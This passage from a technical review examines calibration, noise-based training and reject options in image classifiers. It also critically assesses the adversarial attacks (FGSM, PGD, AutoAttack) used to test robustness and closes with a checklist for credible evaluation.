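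Mixup can also make calibration worse. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the ECE was 2.3% after ordinary training, 1.9% with α = 0.4 and 10% with α = 1. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.9% after ordinary training, 3.5% with α = 0.5 and 9.1% with α = 1. With α = 1 the networks were underconfident because too many training labels were far from certain. Blending the images without the labels gave no comparable benefit, so the blended labels seem to matter most.

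### Training on noise before any real data

Noise can also prepare a network for training. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, train a network on noise with random labels before it sees a single real picture. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of Gaussian noise images the size of the real pictures, and give each one a class label at random.
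2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on these labels, then throw the batch away and draw new images and new labels for the next step.
3. When this phase is over, train on real pictures in the usual way.

The labels have nothing to do with the images, so the network can't learn to predict them. With K classes, each label is equally likely for every image, and the expected cross-entropy loss on an image is

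$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k \;\ge\; \log K$$

The loss reaches its minimum, log K, only when every p_k equals 1/K. With ten classes the minimum is 2.30, while a network that gave one class 91% and the others 1% each would have an expected loss of 4.15. Training therefore pushes the output for noise towards uniform. Fresh labels are needed at every step, because a network that repeatedly saw the same noise images with the same labels could memorise them and become confident.

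Outlier Exposure uses the same loss on its outliers, but Cheon and Paik stop using noise when the main training starts. After that, no term in the loss keeps the output uniform on unfamiliar inputs, so any benefit has to come from the initial weights that the noise training produced.

After noise pretraining, the builder still has to set a confidence threshold for rejecting inputs, as with an ordinary classifier. The pretraining does not create a noise class.

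Cheon and Paik first examined untrained networks. A small network with two inputs and two classes, with the usual random starting weights, had high confidence in some parts of its input space and favoured one class. After training on noise, its confidence was close to 50% everywhere they tested. They found the same pattern in larger networks that take CIFAR-10-sized images. During noise training, these networks' confidence on CIFAR-10 and SVHN pictures, which they had not seen, fell towards 10%, while accuracy stayed at 10%.

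They then trained fully connected networks, with 2 to 6 layers and 256 units in each hidden layer, on subsets of 500 to 32,000 real images from CIFAR-10. They compared networks with and without noise pretraining, ten of each. Pretraining lowered the ECE at every depth and training-set size they tried (P < 0.001). The effect was largest for deep networks trained on little data, which were also the worst calibrated without pretraining. In the main comparison, the pretrained networks were also more accurate, and the gap between their average confidence and accuracy was not significantly different from zero. Pretrained networks still had a lower ECE when the two kinds were compared at equal accuracy.

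They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on OOD images of house numbers from SVHN. Pretraining lowered the average confidence on the house numbers, bringing it closer to chance, and raised the AUROC of confidence. The drop in confidence was statistically significant, but the test used 10,000 images, enough to make even a tiny difference significant. The AUROC result is stronger evidence because it compares ten networks with ten others. These results bear on all three questions, but only for one far-OOD dataset.

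The experiments do not establish Cheon and Paik's claim that random starting weights are the general cause of overconfidence. When Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way, it was underconfident early on and overconfident only at the end. Its overconfidence seems to have come from continuing to fit the training labels after accuracy had levelled off. Cheon and Paik's own results show that the amount of data and the depth of the network also affect calibration.

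They acknowledge in their preprint that they used simple tasks and small networks, and did not test the method in real applications or on standard benchmarks. They are confident that it will work in larger models because those also output probabilities. This is a weak argument, since a larger model may train for much longer and lose any benefit from noise pretraining. They also compare the method only with the same training without noise, so the results don't show whether noise pretraining beats temperature scaling.

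*Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026. KAIST, the researchers' university, lists the initialisation of nearly all deep learning models among the expected uses in its press release, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*. The preprint's experiments are too small to support such a broad claim. The method is easy to try, though, because it needs no outlier data and no change to the network, and a builder can measure its effect with a few extra training runs.

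### Training on noise after the classifier is finished

*Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2026) presents GUIDE, which uses noise after the classifier has been trained. GUIDE leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a small additional network on its internal values. An earlier version of the paper, *Guided Uncertainty Learning Using a Post-Hoc Evidential Meta-Model* (2025), describes the method in detail.

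The procedure first traces each prediction back through the classifier to find which layers and pixels contribute most to it. It keeps the smallest set of layers that accounts for a chosen share of the total contribution, such as 90%. The additional network takes those layers as input and outputs a number α_k ≥ 1 for each class. Its probability for class k is α_k/S, where S is the sum of all the α values. With ten classes, each class gets 10% if every α is 1, while a class with an α of 91 gets 91% if the others are all 1. S measures the total evidence, so the system should not trust an input with a low S.

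The training images are known-class pictures with a growing share s of their pixels turned black or white, starting with the pixels that matter most. The target for each picture moves from its true label towards uniform as s grows:

$$\tilde{s} = s\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\right), \qquad \text{target for the true class} = 1 - \tilde{s} + \frac{\tilde{s}}{K}$$

Here c is the probability the original classifier assigns to the true class on the corrupted picture. With ten classes and 80% of the pixels corrupted, the target is 57% if c is 90%, and 28% if c is 10%. At nearly full corruption, with c at 10%, the target is about 10%. Early training uses mostly clean or lightly corrupted pictures, and later training uses mostly heavily corrupted ones. When the prediction disagrees with the target, an extra penalty grows with S, which discourages strong evidence for wrong answers.

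Unlike a noise class, this design keeps the original classifier's weights fixed, so its accuracy can't fall, and the builder doesn't have to collect outliers. Reading several layers may also reveal differences between inputs that are missing from the final embedding.

The drawback is that all the training images come from known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a classifier memorised the noise in such images and did no better on new kinds of OOD input. GUIDE's gradual targets may avoid this problem. Barker and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 77% in OOD detection, with performance on known classes preserved, but this doesn't show how much confidence remains on OOD inputs. They also define near-OOD datasets as ones that share some classes with the training data, whereas OpenOOD keeps the classes separate. An image from a shared class has a correct label, so rejecting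 it isn't clearly a success.

GUIDE also trains for low confidence on noisy pictures of known classes, which suits only a builder who wants to reject them.

### An unknown class without outlier data

An extra class can also serve calibration alone. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, add an output for "unknown" and train it only on pictures of known classes. For a picture of class y, the loss is

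$$L = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\left[\,t\log p_y + \beta\,(1-t)\log p_{\text{unk}}\right]$$

where p_unk is the probability of the unknown class. The formula has three parts beyond ordinary cross-entropy:

- The factor (1 − p_y)^γ shrinks the loss on pictures that the network already classifies confidently. It comes from an older method called focal loss. With γ = 2, a picture with p_y = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one with p_y = 0.5 keeps 25%.
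- The target t starts at 1. After each pass over the data it becomes αt + (1 − α)p_y, so it drifts down for pictures on which the network keeps giving the true class a low probability.
- The penalty β is the highest probability among all classes except y, minus p_unk. It is zero when the unknown class ranks first among them.

Suppose there are two known classes, with p_y = 0.5 for the true class, t = 0.5 and γ = 2. If the other known class gets 0.3 and the unknown class 0.2, then β is 0.1 and the loss is 0.107. Swapping the two values gives a β of 0 and a loss of 0.087. The loss is therefore lower when leftover probability goes to "unknown" instead of to a wrong class.

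No picture is labeled "unknown", so the network learns that class from known pictures it finds hard. This trains it to reject ambiguous inputs, not inputs that are far from everything. Consistent with this, it gave the "unknown" class more probability on pictures it misclassified.

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues tested the loss on CIFAR-10, SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Food-101 (photographs of 101 dishes), with five runs per setting. They trained for 300 passes over the data, or 50 for the pretrained transformer. The table compares the loss with ordinary cross-entropy training, with and without temperature scaling.

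| Known classes and network | Accuracy: Socrates Loss | Accuracy: cross-entropy | ECE: Socrates Loss | ECE: cross-entropy | ECE: cross-entropy with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 88.4% | 88.5% | 4.4% | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 97.3% | 97.2% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 77.7% | 78.3% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.3% | 72.1% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 3.0% |
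| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 77.4% | 77.8% | 2.9% | 10.2% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, transformer from scratch | 49.1% | 49.0% | 4.1% | 16.4% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained transformer | 91.8% | 71.0% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 7.6% |

Socrates Loss has a much lower ECE than plain cross-entropy in five of the seven settings, at almost the same accuracy. Compared with temperature-scaled cross-entropy, it is clearly better on Food-101, about equal on CIFAR-10 and with the ResNet-110, and worse in three settings. Cross-entropy accuracy in the last row varied by 19 points between runs, so the cross-entropy ECE there is not very informative. Temperature scaling is simpler but needs held-out labelled pictures, and Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that it leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't help someone who wants to fine-tune a calibrated model.

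Most of the improvement seems to come from the focal factor, not the unknown class. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, the researchers varied γ and α separately and measured the ECE on validation images. Removing the focal factor (γ = 0) gave an ECE of 11.9%, compared with 6.9% for γ = 1 and 3.3% for γ = 2. Removing the unknown-class term (α = 1, which keeps t at 1) gave 3.4%, compared with 3.3% for the best setting, α = 0.999.

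The unknown-class term is small even at that setting. If p_y stays at 0.7, t is still about 0.92 after 300 passes, so the term's weight is at most 0.08β. Four of the seven settings in the table use α = 0.999, and the transformer trained from scratch uses α = 1. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues prefer 0.999 because the ECE was steadier during training. They also found that removing any component worsened calibration. Lower values of α were harmful. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 35% at α = 0.8, against 72% at 0.999.

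In the same experiments, Socrates Loss with γ = 1 had an ECE of 6.9% on validation pictures. This is similar to the 7.5% for plain focal loss, also with γ = 1, on the CIFAR-100 test pictures with VGG-16. Much of Socrates Loss's advantage over focal loss in this setting may therefore come from a better choice of γ.

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues leave open how well the method performs on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Nothing in the training directs unfamiliar pictures to the unknown class, so a builder should test that class on OOD data before using it as a reject option.

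### Calibration of prototype heads

Few studies measure the calibration of prototype heads. Most of the prototype papers described above report accuracy and detection, and the scores of RBF heads are not probabilities. Softmax over distances produces probabilities, and its constant γ works like 1/T in temperature scaling, so a builder can calibrate such a head by tuning γ on held-out pictures without changing the prototypes.

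Temperature scaling adjusts a single constant, so it can't correct every calibration error. *Mochi* (2026), a paper on models for graph data, includes a test on synthetic embeddings. When all the embeddings were shifted away from the origin, softmax over prototype scores had an ECE of 44%, and temperature scaling lowered it only to about 22%. The scores were dot products between embeddings and prototypes, so the shift added a different amount to each class's logit.

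Suppose the embedding is a single number and two classes have prototypes at 1 and −1. Adding 3 to everything moves the prototypes to 4 and 2. An input on the second prototype also moves to 2, where its dot products with the prototypes are 8 and 4. Softmax then gives the first class 98%, which is wrong, and changing the temperature T doesn't change the chosen class. The squared distances are 4 and 0, as they were before the shift, so a distance-based head gets the right answer. In a second test in *Mochi*, where some prototypes were longer than others, the ECE was 12%, and temperature scaling reduced it to about 8%. Ridge logistic regression, a conventional linear classifier, had an ECE of 0.1%.

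Ray and Srivastava measured calibration on real images and got better results. Their classifier, a simplified version of VOLTA, passes each image through a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, whose weights stay fixed. A small trained network then turns the output into an embedding of length 1. The logits are the cosines between this embedding and one learned prototype per class, divided by a learned temperature. The classifier is trained with only cross-entropy, followed by temperature scaling.

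On CIFAR-10 this gave an ECE of 1.0%, compared with 2.7% for an ordinary network with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100 the ECE was 1.7%, compared with 3.1% for the most accurate of the ten other methods tested. The comparison favours the prototype head because it used ImageNet features, while the other methods used a small convolutional network trained from scratch. Some figures in the paper also conflict. For example, the ECE of dropout on CIFAR-10 is 1.9% in one passage and above 4% in another. The results show that a prototype head can be well calibrated, but they don't show that the prototypes are the reason.

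The same classifiers were weaker at detecting OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 photographs as OOD inputs, the AUROC was 80.2%, against 84.2% for dropout. The highest reported AUROC was 86.1%, for another prototype head that measures distances in a curved (hyperbolic) space. Ray and Srivastava describe that head as considerably worse calibrated.

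## Testing against adversarial noise

The tests so far use noise and pictures that nobody designed to fool the classifier. An attacker can instead compute an input from a model, and many classifiers that handle random noise well fail completely on computed noise. "Noise" can mean three different things here:

- *Random noise* does not depend on the classifier. It can be a whole image of static or a random change to a real picture.
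- *Optimised noise* starts as static. A program then adjusts the pixels until the classifier reports high confidence in a known class, although a person still sees only static.
- A *small perturbation* changes a real picture slightly, in a way computed to change the output. A person would still give the picture the same label.

Attacks usually change each pixel's brightness by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. Common values of ε are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR.

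Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR image, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 8/255 typically moves the logit by only about 0.017, because the changes mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by 8/255 and lower the others by the same amount, which moves the logit by 0.96, about 55 times as far.

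In a neural network, the effect of a pixel depends on the rest of the image, so the attacker computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the image back within the limit if needed. AutoAttack, a popular standard test, combines four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two forms of PGD, one attack that looks for the nearest class boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

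### What counts as a defence when the classifier can reject

A classifier that can reject inputs may label a perturbed image of a known class correctly, mislabel it or reject it. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) count a rejection as a failed attack, because the attacker wanted a wrong label and drew attention instead. They argue that rejecting a medical image may only lead to an extra test, while a wrong diagnosis can do harm.

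However, an attacker who wants to stop a system from working only needs it to reject its inputs. Suppose classifier A labels 50 of 100 perturbed pictures correctly, rejects 10 and mislabels 40, while classifier B labels 3 correctly, rejects 96 and mislabels 1. B makes far fewer mistakes but is nearly useless on these pictures. A classifier that rejects everything never gives a wrong label, so a low error rate means little unless we also know the share of correct labels and the rejection rate on clean pictures.

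For an unfamiliar image, the attack succeeds if the classifier accepts it under any label.

### Training on worst-case noise

Hein and colleagues compared two ways of training on noise. The simpler one, CEDA, adds random noise images and penalises the highest log-probability on each. The other, ACET, searches around each noise image z for the nearby image u that gets the most confidence, and penalises that one:

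$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{\lVert u-z\rVert_\infty \le 0.3}\;\max_k \log p_k(u)\right]$$

The search uses 40 steps of PGD. Half the noise images are uniform noise and half are training pictures with their pixels shuffled. The researchers then blur all of them and stretch their contrast to create some larger patches of light and dark. At test time, the attack on noise images uses 200 steps. The table shows the mean confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks, for which chance is 10%.

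| Test images | Ordinary training | Random noise (CEDA) | Worst-case noise (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of the training type | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Optimised noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

CEDA looks perfect on random noise, but an attacker can restore almost full confidence by slightly changing the same images. ACET prevents this without raising the error rate, which was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary training. On MNIST, training on random noise was already enough, as confidence on optimised noise was 10.2% for CEDA and 16.2% for ACET.

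ACET never trains on perturbed real pictures, so its lower confidence on them is a side effect. The drop is too small to detect them on CIFAR-10, where confidence separated perturbed from clean pictures with an AUROC of 51%. The AUROC was 78% on SVHN and 27% on CIFAR-100. The perturbation limit was 0.1 on the three colour datasets, about three times the usual limit.

ACET doesn't remove the high confidence far from the data either. With ACET, the median factor by which noise had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

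### A noise class against perturbed digits

Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, tested whether a noise class, which he calls a null class, can also catch perturbed images. He starts with three-pixel images. A "down ramp" is two neighbouring pixels with brightness 2/3 and 1/3, and an "up ramp" is the reverse. Either can occupy the left or the right pair, and each pixel gets random noise of up to 0.05. The possible images fill a cube, and the real ramps take up about 0.2% of it if the spare pixel is black.

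A small convolutional network trained only on ramps divided the whole cube between the two classes. Parts of the "up" region lay close to real down ramps, so a small change to a down ramp could move it into the "up" region. After Roos replaced half the training images with uniform noise labelled as null, the two ramp regions shrank to fit the real ramps closely, and the rest of the cube became null.

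Uniform noise can do this in three dimensions. If each of the 30 training epochs had 1,000 images, the network saw about 15,000 noise images, or nearly two for every cell of a grid with steps of 0.05. Nothing like this coverage is possible with MNIST's 784 pixels, so there Roos used three kinds of null image:

- uniform noise
- *shuffled digits*, made by cutting a digit into square tiles and rearranging them, with tiles from 1 to 14 pixels wide
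- *mixed digits*, the average of two digits from different classes

Null images made up half of each batch on average. Roos trained a baseline network without null images and seven others, one for each combination of the three kinds, and repeated this with 30 random seeds. Accuracy on clean digits averaged 99.23% for the baseline and about 99% for the others.

Roos generated the attacks with FGSM on the baseline network. For each of 1,000 digits per seed, he looked for the smallest ε that made the baseline mislabel it. The most common values were near 0.2, and more than 80% were below 0.4. He then gave the perturbed images to the seven null-trained networks, and in a further test varied ε from 0 to 1.

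Training with uniform noise alone gave only slightly better protection than the baseline. Networks trained with mixed digits resisted misclassification up to an ε of about 0.6, and those trained with shuffled digits resisted it from about 0.5 upwards. Networks trained with both kinds misclassified almost no images at any ε, but they rejected nearly all images perturbed by more than 0.1, including many that a person could read easily.

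Roos explains the pattern by the geometry of MNIST. Most pixels are almost black or almost white, so a digit lies near a corner of the space of possible images. FGSM moves it away from that corner along a face. Averages of two digits also lie on the faces, because a pixel that is white in one digit and black in the other becomes grey. Training on these averages teaches the network to reject images between the corners. Shuffled digits are still black and white, so they teach it to reject corners where there are no real digits.

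This is a weak test, because Roos computed every attack on the baseline. The null-trained networks therefore faced attacks that were made for a different network and ignored their null output. The networks trained with uniform noise serve as a rough control. They made almost as many mistakes as the baseline, so the attacks do carry over between networks, and training with shuffled and mixed digits did make a real difference. Roos notes that photographs and multi-step attacks such as PGD remain untested.

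Hosseini and colleagues had earlier trained a null output on perturbed pictures of known classes, using digits and traffic signs. The training target depends on the size of the perturbation. For example, if an attack that changes 5% of the pixels can fool the network on half the validation pictures, training pictures with 5% of their pixels changed get a null target of 50%. The remaining 50% is divided among the ordinary labels, with most going to the true one. A slightly perturbed picture should therefore keep its label, which is more useful than rejecting it.

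The method classified 99.46% of digits and 97.37% of traffic signs correctly, compared with 99.35% and 97.77% for an ordinary network. None of the attacks fooled it on digits. On traffic signs, attacks that changed a few pixels a lot almost never worked, and attacks that changed all pixels a little worked less than 10% of the time. Medium-sized perturbations were the most effective, because the network kept the true label for small ones and rejected large ones.

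These attackers also didn't know the network's weights. They trained a substitute on as few as 100 labelled digits, computed perturbations on it and tried them on the real target. In some tests they also queried the target for labels. Such attacks are a threat, since they made an ordinary MNIST network give the attacker's chosen label 66% of the time with 10% of the pixels changed. But the results don't show what happens when the attacker knows the weights.

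### Prototypes without adversarial training

*Adversarial training* adds perturbed pictures with their true labels to the training data. Fostiropoulos and Itti tried to get similar robustness from a prototype head alone. Their Supervised Contrastive Prototype Learning uses the loss

$$\log\left[1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{s_i - s_y}\right] + \lambda\,\lVert\phi(x) - m_y\rVert$$

where s_i is the similarity between the embedding and the closest prototype of class i. Their table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The middle column is their version of Yang and colleagues' distance-based loss.

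| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Distance-based loss | Supervised Contrastive Prototype Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.76% | 82.28% | 88.98% |
| FGSM (one step) | 10.83% | 26.37% | 56.80% |
| PGD (7 steps) | 0.10% | 6.37% | 31.56% |
| PGD (7 steps, random start) | 0.48% | 10.07% | 44.86% |

The method's accuracy under AutoAttack was only 11.1%, although every other method in the comparison scored 0%. This makes its rise from 0.10% to 31.56% without training on perturbed images less remarkable than it would otherwise be.

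Training length matters even more. Fostiropoulos and Itti tested several checkpoints of each network and reported the best one. In separate experiments, they trained the same model for 100 epochs, and its accuracy under the seven-step attack was 5.24%. None of its variants in those experiments exceeded 7%. On SVHN, this accuracy fell from 56.1% to 8.5%. If they picked the best checkpoint using the test images, the main results are also too favourable.

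The loss itself is probably not the source of the robustness. Its first term is algebraically the same as ordinary cross-entropy over the scores s_i, so with one prototype per class it is essentially the loss of Yang and colleagues, which did much worse in the table. The difference in results probably comes from the settings or the choice of training stage.

The paper also includes a proof that robustness improves without limit as the number of embedding dimensions grows. But the proof assumes that the perturbation has a positive similarity to the correct prototype, and an attacker would choose one with a negative similarity. In the experiments, increasing the embedding from 2 to 64 dimensions raised accuracy under attack only from 1.0% to 5.2%.

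Rejection gives the method little protection against adversarial noise. Its confidence separated perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures from clean ones with an AUROC of 66.5%, and the threshold that accepted 95% of clean pictures also accepted 89.9% of perturbed ones.

### Gradient masking

An attack can fail because no small perturbation fools the network, or because such perturbations exist but the gradient doesn't lead the attack to them. In the second case, called *gradient masking*, an attacker with a better method will find them.

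Rounding can mask the gradients of a prototype head. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on the probabilities of the wrong classes. With squared distances and γ = 1, 32-bit arithmetic rounds a wrong class's probability to exactly zero if the squared distance to its prototype exceeds that of the nearest prototype by more than about 104. If this happens for every wrong class, the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the picture unchanged. The picture then counts as correctly classified, even if a small change would have moved it across the boundary. An attack that uses the gap between scores instead of probabilities avoids this problem.

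PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, and an attack with access to the gradients should do more damage than one without it. Results that break either pattern are a sign of gradient masking. Square Attack is useful here, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out, because it needs no gradients, so hidden gradients cannot make the classifier look more robust than it is.

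The results of Fostiropoulos and Itti pass the first check, since PGD does more damage than FGSM. Accuracy falls further under AutoAttack. Masking could explain this, but PGD could also have stopped too early, since it ran for only seven steps. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack brought nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. Two of its training setups appeared to improve robustness under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant.

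### Prototypes with adversarial training

The more credible recent results come from combining prototypes with adversarial training. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-DPNP, in which each class has one vector that serves as both its prototype and its weights in the output layer. The loss pulls embeddings towards their own prototype, pushes each prototype away from the nearest other prototype, and penalises differences between the probabilities for a clean picture and its perturbed copy. Perturbed pictures update the rest of the network but not the prototypes, so they can't shift the class centres.

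The table compares it with three other forms of adversarial training on a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. TRADES also penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs, and AT-HE scales embeddings and weights to a fixed length.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.2% | 57.9% | 25.0% |
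| TRADES | 81.4% | 49.0% | 58.0% | 25.1% |
| AT-HE | 80.3% | 47.3% | 57.1% | 25.7% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.6% | 49.2% | 59.8% | 25.4% |

Nearly all the robustness comes from adversarial training. The prototypes add about one point of accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and less than half a point on CIFAR-100, where AT-HE does slightly better. They also recover one or two points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average angle between a class centre and the nearest other centre was 95° with Adv-DPNP and 74° with standard adversarial training, so much wider separation brought little extra robustness.

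The checks for gradient masking are a good model. Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell only from 53.3% to 52.5% when the steps rose from 20 to 500, and to 52.8% when the random starts rose from 1 to 20. Accuracy was 53.4% under an attack on the method's own loss and 53.7% under an attack on the cross-entropy. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, and accuracy fell to zero as ε grew.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a distance-based head to adversarially trained networks. The method, Hybrid Prototype Mixing, keeps a running average of each class's embeddings. It mixes these averages with prototypes computed from the current batch, using the original output layer's predicted labels to group the images. Each image then gets the label of the nearest mixed prototype.

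Wang argues for distances by claiming that a perturbation of the embedding changes a distance by a smaller fraction than it changes a linear logit. This can't explain robustness when the prototypes are fixed, because expanding the squared distance, as in the distance-softmax example, shows that the nearest-prototype rule has the same class boundaries as some linear layer. Any advantage must come from where the prototypes lie, how training shaped the embedding, or an attack that fails to find the boundary. Wang doesn't establish how the sensitivity of single scores affects the final label.

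Wang's own tests also show that distance alone isn't enough to improve accuracy under attack. On an ImageNet network, a plain distance head lowered that accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%, while the full method raised it to 60.6%. The full method's gains ranged from 1.5 to 5.6 points across eight ImageNet and CIFAR-10 comparisons, and from 0.4 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100. The strongest CIFAR-10 network rose from 74.1% to 76.4% under attack but lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy.

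Gradient masking is a serious problem for this design because choosing a predicted label is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient. An early version that used only the batch prototypes seemed robust, but attacks computed on the original output layer broke it. Wang therefore computes attacks on that layer and on a smoothed copy of the full method, adds Square Attack, and reports the lowest resulting accuracy.

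Even so, the gains need confirmation. Wang used a quarter of the CIFAR test pictures and 40 attack steps instead of the default 100, which he estimates raised all the scores by about half a point. An accuracy of 75% on 2,500 pictures has a standard error of about 0.9 points, although comparing two heads on the same pictures reduces the uncertainty. With batch prototypes, a picture's predicted label can also depend on the other pictures in its batch.

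### Attacking the reject decision

The robustness figures for Adv-DPNP and Hybrid Prototype Mixing concern labels only. A classifier with a reject option has a second decision to attack, and the attack has to match the rule that makes it. For a noise class with logit z_{K+1}, or a distance threshold T, these are the quantities an attacker would increase:

| Attacker's aim | Noise class | Nearest prototype with threshold T |
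|---|---|---|
| Wrong label j on a picture of class y | z_j − max(z_y, z_{K+1}) | d_y − d_j, keeping d_j ≤ T |
| Rejection of a known-class picture | z_{K+1} − the highest known logit | the smallest distance |
| Acceptance of an unfamiliar image | the highest known logit − z_{K+1} | minus the smallest distance |

An attack that only lowers the probability of the true class may cause the classifier to assign a picture to the noise class. If the test counts these rejections as failed attacks, the defence looks stronger than it is.

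Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, used PGD with ε = 8/255 to attack the scores of OOD detectors. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, averaged over eight sets of unfamiliar images. An AUROC below 50% means the attack has reversed the detector's ranking of known and unfamiliar images.

| Detector | No attack | Known pictures attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
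|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ALOE, softmax confidence | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

Distances to class means separated known from unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly when the inputs were clean, but failed completely when both groups were under attack. ATOM trains a noise class partly on perturbed outliers, but does not train on perturbed pictures of known classes. ALOE trains the classifier to give uniform output on outliers and perturbs both groups during training. ATD, the researchers' own method, adds a yes/no output to the embedding of an adversarially trained classifier. It trains this output on perturbed known pictures, perturbed real outliers and generated embeddings.

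Azizmalayeri and colleagues also showed that attacking the wrong target can make a defence look more robust than it is. The AUROC of OSAD, an earlier defence, was 81.3% when the attack aimed at the class label and 54.4% when it aimed at the detector. The original tests of OSAD had attacked only the label.

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) repeated the comparison with OpenOOD datasets and a 40-step attack. Its method trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on outliers, and penalises any change that an attack can make to the probabilities on both known images and outliers. In a two-dimensional example, only a network trained with attacks on both groups resisted attacks on both. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the known classes.

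| Method | CIFAR-100 photographs: no attack | Both attacked | SVHN: no attack | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 90.6% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 91.4% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| ATD | 80.1% | 35.0% | 86.6% | 37.6% |
| HALO | 83.4% | 48.9% | 94.6% | 61.9% |

ATD did much worse here than in its own paper, with an AUROC between 35% and 46% on five of the six datasets when both groups were under attack. HALO did best on those five, but on the two near-OOD datasets its AUROC was only 48.9% for CIFAR-100, no better than guessing, and 57.4% for Tiny ImageNet. Without an attack, HALO scored about seven points lower than Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100. A noise class trained on outliers, even partly perturbed ones, therefore offers no protection against an attacker who can alter both kinds of input. Attacking both groups at once is a harsh test because it effectively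 doubles the allowed perturbation, but ATOM also failed when only the known pictures were under attack.

### A checklist for a credible test

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* draws three requirements from a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues: attacks adapted to the defence, several different attacks, and proof that they have converged. For a classifier that can reject, a full test looks like this:

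1. **Define the attack.** State ε, what the attacker knows, and whether a forced rejection counts as a success.
2. **Attack the complete system.** Include the output layer and the reject rule. AutoAttack needs logits, so a detector based on other scores needs an attack of its own. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) built one for this reason, and it lowered most scores by a further 5 to 10 points compared with 20-step PGD.
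3. **Attack both groups.** Perturb known-class pictures and unfamiliar images, first separately and then together.
4. **Add steps and random starts until the result settles.** For the outlier detector in *RODEO* (2025), the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 87.4% without an attack, 70.2% after 1,000 steps of PGD and 69.3% under AutoAttack. The close agreement between the last two suggests that the attack had nearly converged.
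5. **Look for masked gradients.** Add a gradient-free attack and perturbations computed on other networks. If either does more damage than PGD, the PGD result is too favourable.
6. **Raise ε until accuracy on known classes reaches zero.** If it levels off well above zero, the attack is probably faulty.
7. **Report correct, wrong and rejected shares together.** Use one threshold throughout, set on clean held-out pictures, and give the rejection rate on clean pictures too.
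8. **Include random noise of the same size.** This shows whether the classifier rejects harmless noise as readily as an attack.
9. **Choose the final network before the test.** Pick the training stage on separate validation pictures, and repeat the training with several seeds.
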